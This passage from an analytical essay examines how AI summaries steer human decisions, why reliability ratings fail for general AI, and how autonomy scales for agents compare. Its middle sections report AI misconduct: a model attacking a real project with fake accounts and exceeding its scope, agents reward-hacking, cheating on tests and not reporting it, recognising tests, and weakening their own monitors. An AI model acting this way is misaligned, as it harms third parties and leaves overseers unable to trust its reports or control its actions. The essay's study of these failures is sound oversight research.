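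*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that weaken belief in conspiracy theories, supports the same conclusion. The researchers changed one feature of the conversations at a time, and the effect shrank clearly only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. Someone who wants to steer people with an AI therefore has good reason to let it use facts and to select the facts it uses.

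Giving people facts does not always bring their beliefs closer to the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Compared with people who heard the case against the conspiracy, those who heard the case for it rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. So a company that asked its staff how useful they found an AI's summaries would learn little about whether the summaries misled them.

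Testing people's understanding may not reveal the influence either. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) studied about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The AI generally advised them to cut spending, and the advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But their understanding of economic concepts and their uncertainty about inflation stayed largely the same.

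Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, got a very different result when they let people use a chatbot as they normally would. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

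Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that the strong effects in studies have not shown up in the real world.

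This is good evidence about covert influence on political opinions, and it should make people doubt that a slightly biased assistant will gradually remake its users' views. It is weaker evidence about delegated work. The covert chatbot could influence users only when the topic came up, and many people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A clerk who uses AI summaries to decide on invoices reads a relevant summary before every decision. Her exposure is closer to that in the open conversation, although she can't argue with a summary or have it answer her doubts. She also has weaker prior views about an unfamiliar supplier than most people have about economic policy.

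Even small effects can add up over many decisions. If biased summaries led clerks to decide wrongly on 1% of a company's 100,000 payments in a year, that would be 1,000 wrong decisions, and no single clerk would notice anything odd.

### When a score counts as a decision

European judges have had to rule on whether a machine that only supplies information can count as making a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the bank decided.

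The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a loan being refused. The EU court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making the decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

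In its ruling, the court looked at how much the score determined the bank's answer, which is also what matters in the prosecutor example. A designer using the four stages would separate the two, classifying the score as information analysis and the answer as decision selection by a person.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places strict duties on high-risk systems, and its list of these includes many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. One of the four grounds for exemption is that the system only performs a preparatory task for an assessment. The Act's introductory text gives examples such as indexing, searching and translating documents. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, which rules out credit scores like SCHUFA's.

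Translation and search are reasonable examples, though even a search engine ranks its results. Summaries are harder to classify. Software that condenses a benefits claim from 60 pages to one does prepare an assessment, but it also chooses which facts the official reads. If the Act's test is taken seriously, the exemption should depend on how much the summary changes the official's decisions. The developer makes the initial judgement about whether its own system is exempt, and it usually has no record of what officials decided with the summary or would have decided without it.

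The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on these cases, with practical examples, by February 2026, but the Commission missed the deadline. The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list. It also proposed that developers no longer have to register systems they consider exempt.

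Counting how often people agree with the machine is not enough for either test. A lender whose decisions match a score in 95% of cases may be relying on it heavily, or may be reaching the same conclusions from applicants' payslips. To tell which, someone has to find out what the lender would have decided with a different score or no score.

### What reduces the steering

Access to the raw data is the most common safeguard, but it is weak by itself. On the third of Layton's flights, all 30 pilots looked at the weather radar, and eight still chose the route between the thunderstorms. In the Berlin life-support experiment, most of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. Access is still necessary, because nobody can catch a mistake in a summary without something to compare it with. But people also need a reason to look at the data, and the summary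 may leave them without one.

Telling people about the machine's interests or intentions does not seem to help much. Disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken the fund adviser's influence. In *Just the Facts*, people who were told that the AI would try to persuade them still reduced their belief in a conspiracy by about 9 points, which was not detectably less than in the standard conversation. The judge knows the prosecutor's motives fully and still convicts. Teaching people how AI persuasion works may help more than a warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection from a brief intervention.

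Costello and colleagues found that instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The restriction works there because the case for a conspiracy theory usually needs false claims. It would not constrain the prosecutor, who makes no false claims, or prevent a summary from leaving out the inconvenient half of a file.

A second source of information can help if it is good enough. Suppose the judge gets a second investigation that, like the first, never misses a guilty defendant, and that flags three in seven of the innocent independently of the first. Out of 100 defendants, only about 13 innocent ones would then be flagged by both, so she would convict 43 people and get 87 verdicts right. But the prosecutor could respond by making his own investigation flag everybody. The judge would then have only the second investigation to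 rely on, and would again convict 60 people and get 70 verdicts right.

If the second investigation flagged only one innocent defendant in seven, the prosecutor could never get more than 40 convictions, because the investigation would clear the other 60 defendants beyond doubt. The quality of the second source therefore limits how far the first can steer the decision. A second summary from the same AI model may not be independent, since it is likely to overlook the same things.

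There is little direct evidence about this remedy. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of hearing the case for a conspiracy, but the researchers knew which claims needed correcting. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda, proposes giving people several AI voices instead of one and notes that the effects of such variety are understudied. Layton and colleagues suggested a simpler version, in which the computer displays the best route on each side of a storm and the pilot must choose. They had not tested it and warned that pilots might fixate on the computer's routes and miss a better one.

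People can also commit to a view before they see the machine's. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were no slower, but they were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Layton's pilots faced a similar trade-off, as those who drew their own routes avoided the thunderstorms more often but wasted more fuel.

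So this remedy weakens good influence along with bad. It makes most sense where the person is at least as good as the machine at the judgement, or where the machine's mistakes do much more harm than the person's. An anaesthetist might record her own diagnosis before seeing the software's when the patient is stable, but look at the software's straight away in an emergency.

An organisation can measure how strongly its summaries steer people by giving them the full file without the summary in a random share of cases and comparing the decisions. If decisions split about evenly between two outcomes, it would need roughly 100 cases with the summary and 100 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 20 percentage points, and nearly 1,600 of each to detect a shift of five points. A large lender or benefits office could collect that many cases in a few weeks, but a hospital department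 with a few unusual emergencies a year could not.

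## Why reliability ratings by function fail for general AI

An organisation that compares decisions made with and without an AI summary learns how one version of one system influences its staff on one kind of file. Designers who use the four-stage model need similarly specific knowledge of the machine's reliability at each stage. Parasuraman and colleagues cautioned against relying too heavily on reliability figures, even for single-purpose machines.

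Suppose a hospital's software correctly identifies the cause of a pressure drop in 98% of trial cases. That rating is useful next month only if the hospital still runs the same system, the new patients resemble those in the trial, testers can separate the diagnosis from everything else the software does, and the software goes wrong as often in ordinary use as it did under test. All four conditions are harder to meet for general AI systems than for a drug pump. The pump's engineers can usually freeze the design, list the drugs and flow rates, test the sensor on a bench, and know that the pump runs the same program whether or not an inspector is in the room.

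### Four stages in one answer

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, automates all four stages of the model at once. For example, a clerk uploads a folder, asks what to do about an invoice, and gets back a letter refusing payment. If the refusal is wrong, the software may have skipped a page, misread the contract or weighed the invoice against the contract badly, and the company can't tell which from the letter alone. Counting wrong letters gives the company one reliability rating for the whole job, but the four-stage model needs one for each stage.

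Pak and colleagues also point out that researchers found effects like the lumberjack effect in trained operators doing bounded jobs. Nearly a billion people now use generative AI without that training and for almost any purpose, and it is still unknown whether the old effects persist, intensify or change. The commentary by Pak and colleagues adds no measurements, but it describes the older evidence fairly. The Berlin life-support experiment, for example, studied trained operators doing a bounded job.

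A company can separate the stages again by having the software list the facts, having a clerk check them, and only then asking it for a recommendation. This is probably worth doing in ordinary office work. But a model may analyse a situation differently when someone asks about it than while acting in it, and there is now evidence that some models do.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine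 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's scope in ways that affected real people or organisations.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation. They paused it just before the model submitted the code and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

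The direct question tests the model's information analysis by itself. A company that rated analysis this way would have given Mythos 5 a good mark but learned little about the judgement the model relied on while acting. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning by the model, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to go on. So the decision seems to have shaped the analysis, whereas the four-stage model puts analysis before decision.

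This was a replay of one incident, and the researchers wrote the list of invalid reasons themselves. But other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

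### Tasks that look alike

A rating also assumes that designers know the range of work the system will be given and can tell which cases resemble the ones they tested. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and described its capabilities as a "jagged technological frontier". On 18 tasks in inventing and launching a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. On another task, which combined a spreadsheet with interview notes, about 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

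The researchers had chosen that last task because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong, so the experiment does not show how common such tasks are. An AI with a jagged capability profile does some hard tasks well and fails at others that look similar or easier. In this experiment, trained professionals followed such an AI's wrong answers without noticing the errors.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer AI is still uneven across tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's coding agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimates for August to mid-October as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, though both are skilled technical work at the same company.

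The length of a task, which a manager can at least guess in advance, seems to be a weaker guide to whether the agents will succeed than the kind of task. In October the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That gap is 11 points, compared with 54 between the two kinds of work. Defenders of the four-stage model could argue that its stages predicted the ranking of the two kinds, because monitoring is mostly information automation and writing code is not, but two kinds of work are too few to tell.

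Because success rates vary by task, the average also depends on the mix of work. A team that gives its agents nine monitoring tasks for every serving task would see about 74% succeed. If it moved to an even split, the rate would fall to 52% with the same model. At OpenAI, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March, but the company warned that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they handed over.

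### Conduct that changes with the model

Engineers rate a pump's reliability by counting its failures. With an AI agent, they also have to check whether it did the job at all, because it may engage in reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system or the letter of the request. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

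That example comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
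| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary widely, even between models from the same supplier. Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Gray Swan dated its reports on Hydrogen and Neon six days apart, and one model cheated more than twice as often as the other. A company that rated its system one month and accepted an upgrade the next would hold a rating for a product it no longer used. The upgrade will often be an improvement, but the old rating can't show whether it is.

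The figures are also rough. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. An average over scenarios can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Opus 5.5, but a firm whose work resembled that one scenario would see it cheat every time. Good conduct on one measure also doesn't guarantee good conduct on another. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for the public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers.

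Cheating also distorts ability ratings, because an agent may pass a test by cheating and then fail at the same task at work. NIST, the US standards institute, describes "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test task using information it would not have in the setting the test imitates. In July 2026, UK AISI examined five models' hacking tests for actions that broke the rules, such as searching the internet for the answer. GPT-5.4 attempted such actions in 67 of 475 runs, or 14%, and the lowest rate among the five models was 7.8%, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the study. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds, since its automated monitor may have missed some cases. If an agent passes 90 tests in 100 and cheats in 14, it may have passed as few as 76 without cheating.

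Reliability ratings also go out of date as AI improves. Fortune (2026) reports that MIT researchers estimate AI's success rate on the tasks they studied rose by up to 11 percentage points a year. At that rate, a two-year-old rating understates what a current model can do, though this error is at least on the cautious side. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure.

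### Tests that the model recognises

The National Research Council panel worried that operators in a simulator know something improbable may be about to happen. AI models now raise the same difficulty. When Järviniemi and colleagues compared models, Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much better than its predecessors, and they had no attacks by it to analyse. After reading its reasoning, they thought part of the improvement might come from the model noting more often that its conduct might be under test, which generally led models not to attack. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result.

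Anthropic ran its own analysis and disagrees with AISI on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Test scores would be the same in either case, but the models' conduct at work would differ. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was treating a situation as a test, and found that this shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, found almost nothing on how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

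A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use. Mythos 5 behaved worse, since believing that its targets were part of the exercise gave it a reason to keep attacking them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They add that some models also treat real use as a simulation.

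Suppose an invoice system would pay a supplier against the rules in 2% of real cases, but it recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and always follows the rules in those. It would then break the rules in only 0.2% of tests and have a 37% chance of passing 500 tests without a violation. If it could not recognise tests, that chance would be about one in 24,000. More tests of the same kind would give a better estimate of the 0.2% rate, but would not reveal the 2% rate in real cases.

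### How much a clean record proves

Even if all the assumptions held, the company would need a great many cases. Suppose it tests a system on *n* cases drawn at random from the work the system will do, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that makes this chance less than 5%. For more than about 30 cases, the highest rate it cannot rule out is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

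Because a general AI's reliability is uneven across tasks and inputs, the company needs many more ratings. If it wants to rate the AI at each of four stages, on 50 types of task and under three input conditions (say clean documents, poor scans and foreign languages), it has 600 combinations to test.

| Clean cases per combination | Highest error rate not ruled out | Cases needed for 600 combinations |
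|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 12,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 60,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.8 million |

A company that checked 1,000 cases a day would need nearly five years to reach the last row, and it would have to start again with every new model. The smaller rows give much weaker assurance about any single type of task than about the work overall. If the company checks 1,000 cases spread evenly over the 50 types of task and finds no errors, it can rule out an overall error rate above 0.3% for that mix of work. But that is only 20 cases per type, so the error rate for any one type could be as high as 14%.

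The figure of 1.8 million may be too high. One invoice can supply evidence about all four stages if each stage is graded separately, which cuts the total to 450,000. Tasks where errors do little harm could have an error limit of one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, which requires only 300 cases per combination. Most importantly, the calculation treats success in one combination as no evidence about any other, when surely some of it is. A system that reads German invoices perfectly is probably good at Austrian ones. But it is hard to know how far success on one task carries over to another when the gap between two jobs at OpenAI was 54 points.

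Other assumptions make the figure too low. If the system's true error rate were one in 10,000, ten times better than required, about 155 of the 600 combinations would still show at least one error in 3,000 cases. The company would have to extend those trials, to about 4,700 cases where there was only one error. The 95% confidence also applies to each combination separately. To be 95% confident that none of the 600 exceeds one in 1,000, the company would need about 9,400 error-free cases in each, or 5.6 million in total.

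### Narrower scopes and finer categories

The simplest solution is to rate the system on one job. If the company allows it to handle only one type of invoice, in the three conditions, and grades every stage, it needs 9,000 cases without an error to support a limit of one error in 1,000. A large firm could collect those in weeks, before the next upgrade. This gives up most of the appeal of a general system, but the company can widen the scope later, one trial at a time.

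However, something other than the model has to enforce the scope. Mythos 5 went outside its defined exercise in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Withholding the bank credentials for foreign payments from an invoice system protects much better than a written instruction to leave those payments alone, because without the credentials the system cannot make one, whatever it concludes about its task.

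The company could instead keep the wide scope and sort the work into finer categories, so that each rating covers similar cases. But many of these categories would have too few cases to rate. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to build a separate benchmark for each of 2,087 work activities that the US Department of Labor lists. Starting from about 4.5 million real chatbot conversations, they found 50 suitable cases for only 143 of the activities. They estimated that a search costing 300 times as much would have raised this to about 800. They also tried the department's finer division into 18,796 tasks, but it left too few conversations per task, and their software misclassified conversations more often.

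Fifty cases is a reasonable number for comparing models, but a model that makes no errors on them could still have an error rate of about 6%. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 for each of the 2,087 activities would take 6.3 million error-free cases in total.

Wan and colleagues filled the gaps with artificial cases written by a language model. On 20 activities that had both real and artificial cases, the model rankings from the two kinds had an average correlation of 0.67, so the artificial cases are a useful but imperfect substitute. They also found that models rank in much the same order from one activity to the next. This doesn't rule out jaggedness, because the benchmarks score each answer against that of a reference model, which shows which model is better at an activity but not how often it is right. Two models could keep the same order while both did well at keeping records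 and badly at giving advice. The ten models are also older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Predicting and catching individual failures

A rating for a whole category would matter less if the system could identify which of its answers were doubtful. Suppose it gets 100 of 10,000 invoices wrong and sends the 1,000 with the lowest confidence to a clerk. If those contain 80 of the errors, the system handles the other 9,000 with 20 errors, a rate of about 0.2% instead of 1%. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 1,000 contain about ten errors and the rate stays at 1%. The company has to test which is the case. To show that the confident answers are wrong less than once in 1,000, it again needs 3,000 answers without an error. But one such test covers all the confident answers, as long as a given level of confidence means the same error rate on every kind of task.

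The AISI experiments are a small test of this idea for conduct, because a company could ask a model before each action whether it would harm anyone, and block the action if the answer is yes. With 16 pieces of added evidence, this check would have stopped most of the attacks by Mythos 5. With none, as in the original situation, it would probably have failed, since the model usually gave the right answer only after about four additions. The check works when evidence of harm is plentiful, which is also when an ordinary filter or a human reviewer would be most likely to notice the harm. Asking the model afterwards is no more dependable. In the July study of cheating, models did not always admit to breaking the rules, and reading their reasoning did not expose every case either.

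Monitoring a system in use avoids two of the problems with testing, because the inputs are real and there is no test for the model to recognise. The evidence on how much monitors catch is mixed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work for unauthorised access to outside systems and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. That scan found all four incidents and nothing else as severe, but nobody knows whether both searches missed others.

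Bad reasoning can also get past a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's invalid reasoning would have justified what it did. EconoTimes mentions an October 2026 OpenAI report that two of the company's internal coding agents had weakened the safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. The monitor therefore has to run where the agent cannot change it.

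A company can adjust its estimate of the error rate to allow for an imperfect monitor. If the monitor catches a share *s* of errors and finds none in *n* cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/(*n* × *s*). After 3,000 cases with no errors found, the limit is about 0.13% if the monitor catches 80% of errors and 0.5% if it catches 20%. To estimate *s*, the company has to plant errors or have people recheck a random sample by hand, and the estimate will be worst for the kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

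Monitoring also happens after the system acts, unless the system waits for the result. If an invoice system pays a fake supplier and the monitor flags it a day later, the company may still get its money back. But if a pump gives a patient the wrong drug, finding out a day later can only help protect later patients.

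## Autonomy scales for AI agents and records of their use

A company may know how often its invoice agent makes mistakes and how many a monitor catches, but it still has to decide which steps the agent may take alone. Since 2025, researchers and companies have written several scales to help with this decision for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to act, for example by sending emails or running code. The scales draw on the ten levels and on the levels of driving automation, but none sets a separate level for each of the four stages.

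### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to work without the user. They name each level after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Do the work and call on the agent for help |
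| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, share out tasks and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent | Answer questions and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Supply passwords, clear obstacles and approve consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. In their example, a user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy, and the same agent, with the same model and tools, handles the request at all five levels. At level 2, the user might let the agent read and summarise reports while analysing the data themselves. At level 4, the agent picks the datasets itself and asks only for things like a password. At level 5, it delivers a finished report. A strong agent can therefore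 work at a low level, and a weak one at a high level if its job is simple enough. Parasuraman and colleagues had earlier also treated the level as the designer's choice.

The level 2 example divides the work by function, much as the four-stage model would, but the label "level 2" doesn't show how the work is divided. An agent that did all the data analysis while the user did the reading could also be at level 2, although its mistakes would be harder to spot.

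Feng and colleagues suggest level 1 for high-stakes expert work and level 4 for work with many minor decisions, but they give no rule for choosing. They also concede that level 4 depends on the agent knowing which actions are consequential, and that a user who has lost interest may approve actions carelessly. A misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with the user's, could exploit that.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent will operate with particular tools in a particular setting. Changing the tools or the setting would invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would first give it benchmark tasks with no user to help, then add more help in each round until it passed. Feng and colleagues have not run this test. Its serious flaw is that it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which is different from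 whether the agent waits for help. Suppose an invoice agent pays the wrong suppliers when left alone and gets payments right only when a clerk directs every step. The test would put it at level 1, and a company might conclude that the agent does nothing without instructions.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate an agent's abilities and its authority on separate scales in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They work for ExxonMobil, which needed a way to review its own agents. The capability scale runs from C1, for systems that recognise patterns when called, to C5, for systems that could run a whole operation. The permission scale runs from A1 to A5, and at A2 the agent only makes recommendations. At A3 it acts, but a person must approve the action or be able to undo it, or the company must have some other way to limit the damage. At A4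 people set a goal and limits but don't approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. At A5 people set only policies.

In the ExxonMobil procedure, an agent's capability level sets the highest permission it can have. Reviewers then lower the permission until the company can accept the risk, and send the agent back for redesign if even A1 is too risky. The resulting limit resembles the upper bound in Parasuraman and colleagues' four-stage model, but they started from how well people would work with the machine. The ExxonMobil procedure has no step for measuring whether supervisors notice mistakes.

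The permission scale also mixes stages. At A1 an agent may carry out a small task on command, while at A2 it may only advise, so moving up from A1 to A2 reduces its authority to act.

Zheng and colleagues applied the scheme to two systems the company uses. One finds gaps in drilling data, works out the cause and reruns the job that should have filled them. They rated it C4 but allowed it only A3, because an unsupervised rerun could corrupt data other systems depend on. They considered A3 acceptable because staff can check the results against the original data and reverse the repairs.

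The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 reports a year on oil and gas wells. It has C3 capability but is permitted only to advise (A2). Engineers have no independent answer to check its conclusions against, and they cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

Reversibility therefore directly affects permission, which is a strength of the scheme. The argument for the second system is weaker. Zheng and colleagues expect human reviewers to catch flawed recommendations, but participants in the icing and life-support experiments often failed to do so, and the engineers have less to check recommendations against than those participants did. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often either system made errors or how often reviewers caught them, and they leave evaluation to future work.

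### Risk scores and permissions for each task

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, take an agent's autonomy as given and calculate how strictly a company should control it. Reviewers score 12 features from 1 to 3, including the agent's authority to act, the sensitivity of its data, how many people a mistake could affect and whether anyone can undo its actions. A 3 on any feature, or level 5 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, puts the agent in the highest of three tiers. Controls for that tier include outside validation and continuous monitoring, and the agent may need approval from the company's board.

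Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging could not hide one severe risk. Reviewers also calculate the average score, but it cannot change the result, because a single 2 is enough for the middle tier if no feature scores 3, and an average of 1.5 or more is impossible without a 2. The tier therefore depends almost entirely on the highest score. Of the seven example agents, four are in the top tier and none is in the lowest. No feature covers how often the agent is wrong, which is one of the main criteria in the four-stage model.

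In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose setting authority for each task rather than for the agent as a whole. They list 11 features of a task that matter, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result and whether the task's effects can be undone. An agent could have standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it would get access only for the duration of the task, and sometimes would also need a person's approval. If nobody could check a task's result, the delegator would split the task into smaller ones until each could be checked.

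Splitting by what people can check would often separate the stages too. A clerk can easily check whether an agent read an invoice total correctly, but it is much harder to check whether the agent was right to refuse payment for poor work.

Of these schemes, the one proposed by Tomašev and colleagues takes most account of the people involved. They warn that people stop reading approval requests if an agent sends too many, so they want the agent to demand more thought only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They also suggest sometimes giving people work that an agent could do, to preserve their skills. Agents with good records would get more freedom, while others would face limits such as a cap on the value of each transaction. They recognise that an agent could build up a good record by accepting only easy tasks. They report no experiment testing whether the scheme works.

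*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) divides authority into carrying out a task, breaking it into parts, starting new tasks and changing how the team works together. For software projects, this division could be a useful alternative to the four stages. But the paper combines these kinds of authority into five levels, none of which lets an agent break up a task without also letting it start new ones.

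| Scheme | Separate level for each stage? | What sets the level or the controls? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-stage model | Yes | Human performance, then reliability and the cost of error | Partly, in experiments |
| Feng and colleagues | No | The designer's choice, with advice about stakes | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | No | Capability sets a limit, and risk and reversibility can lower it | Applied to two systems, with no results reported |
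| Liu and colleagues | No | The highest of 12 risk scores | Illustrative scores only |
| Tomašev and colleagues | No, but a separate decision for each task | Stakes, reversibility and the agent's record | No |
| Hasan and colleagues | No, but four other kinds of authority | The task, its context and how the team works | One worked example |

### One invoice agent under two schemes

Suppose a company is considering three arrangements for an agent that can read invoices, compare them with orders, decide which to pay and send the money. In the first, the agent advises and a clerk makes each payment. In the second, the agent adds payments to a queue that goes to the bank at midnight, and the clerk can cancel any of them before then. In the third, the agent pays immediately within a fixed budget. For each arrangement, the table gives the permission level needed under the ExxonMobil scheme, assuming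 the agent is capable enough, and the tier under the TrustX scheme.

| Arrangement | Permission level | Tier, confidential business data | Tier, regulated data such as medical bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent advises, clerk pays | A2 | Middle | Top |
| Agent queues payments, clerk can cancel | A3 | Top | Top |
| Agent pays immediately within a budget | A4 | Top | Top |

The schemes differ most clearly on the midnight queue. Under the ExxonMobil scheme, the queue makes payments reversible, so reviewers could accept the agent making them without approval for each one. Under the TrustX scheme, "full transaction execution authority" scores 3, and a low score for reversibility cannot offset it. The company would need the same strict controls with the queue as with immediate payment, so the scheme gives it no reason to build the queue.

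If the agent handles medical bills, it stays in the top tier even if it loses all authority to pay. Liu and colleagues could fairly reply that an agent that only gives advice can still leak patients' data. But the company then has one tier for leaks and wrong payments, which need different controls.

Reviewers might disagree on an agent's tier, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different people may score the same agent differently. In their own worked example, they give a transaction agent a 1 for authority to act, the score for systems that only read or advise, although they describe such agents as executing payments. The agent lands in the middle tier, below a decision-support system that leaves every decision to a person but may handle regulated data.

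Neither scheme requires reviewers to find out what share of the agent's mistakes the clerk catches, so they can't tell whether moving the agent from A3 to A2 would prevent enough harm to justify her time.

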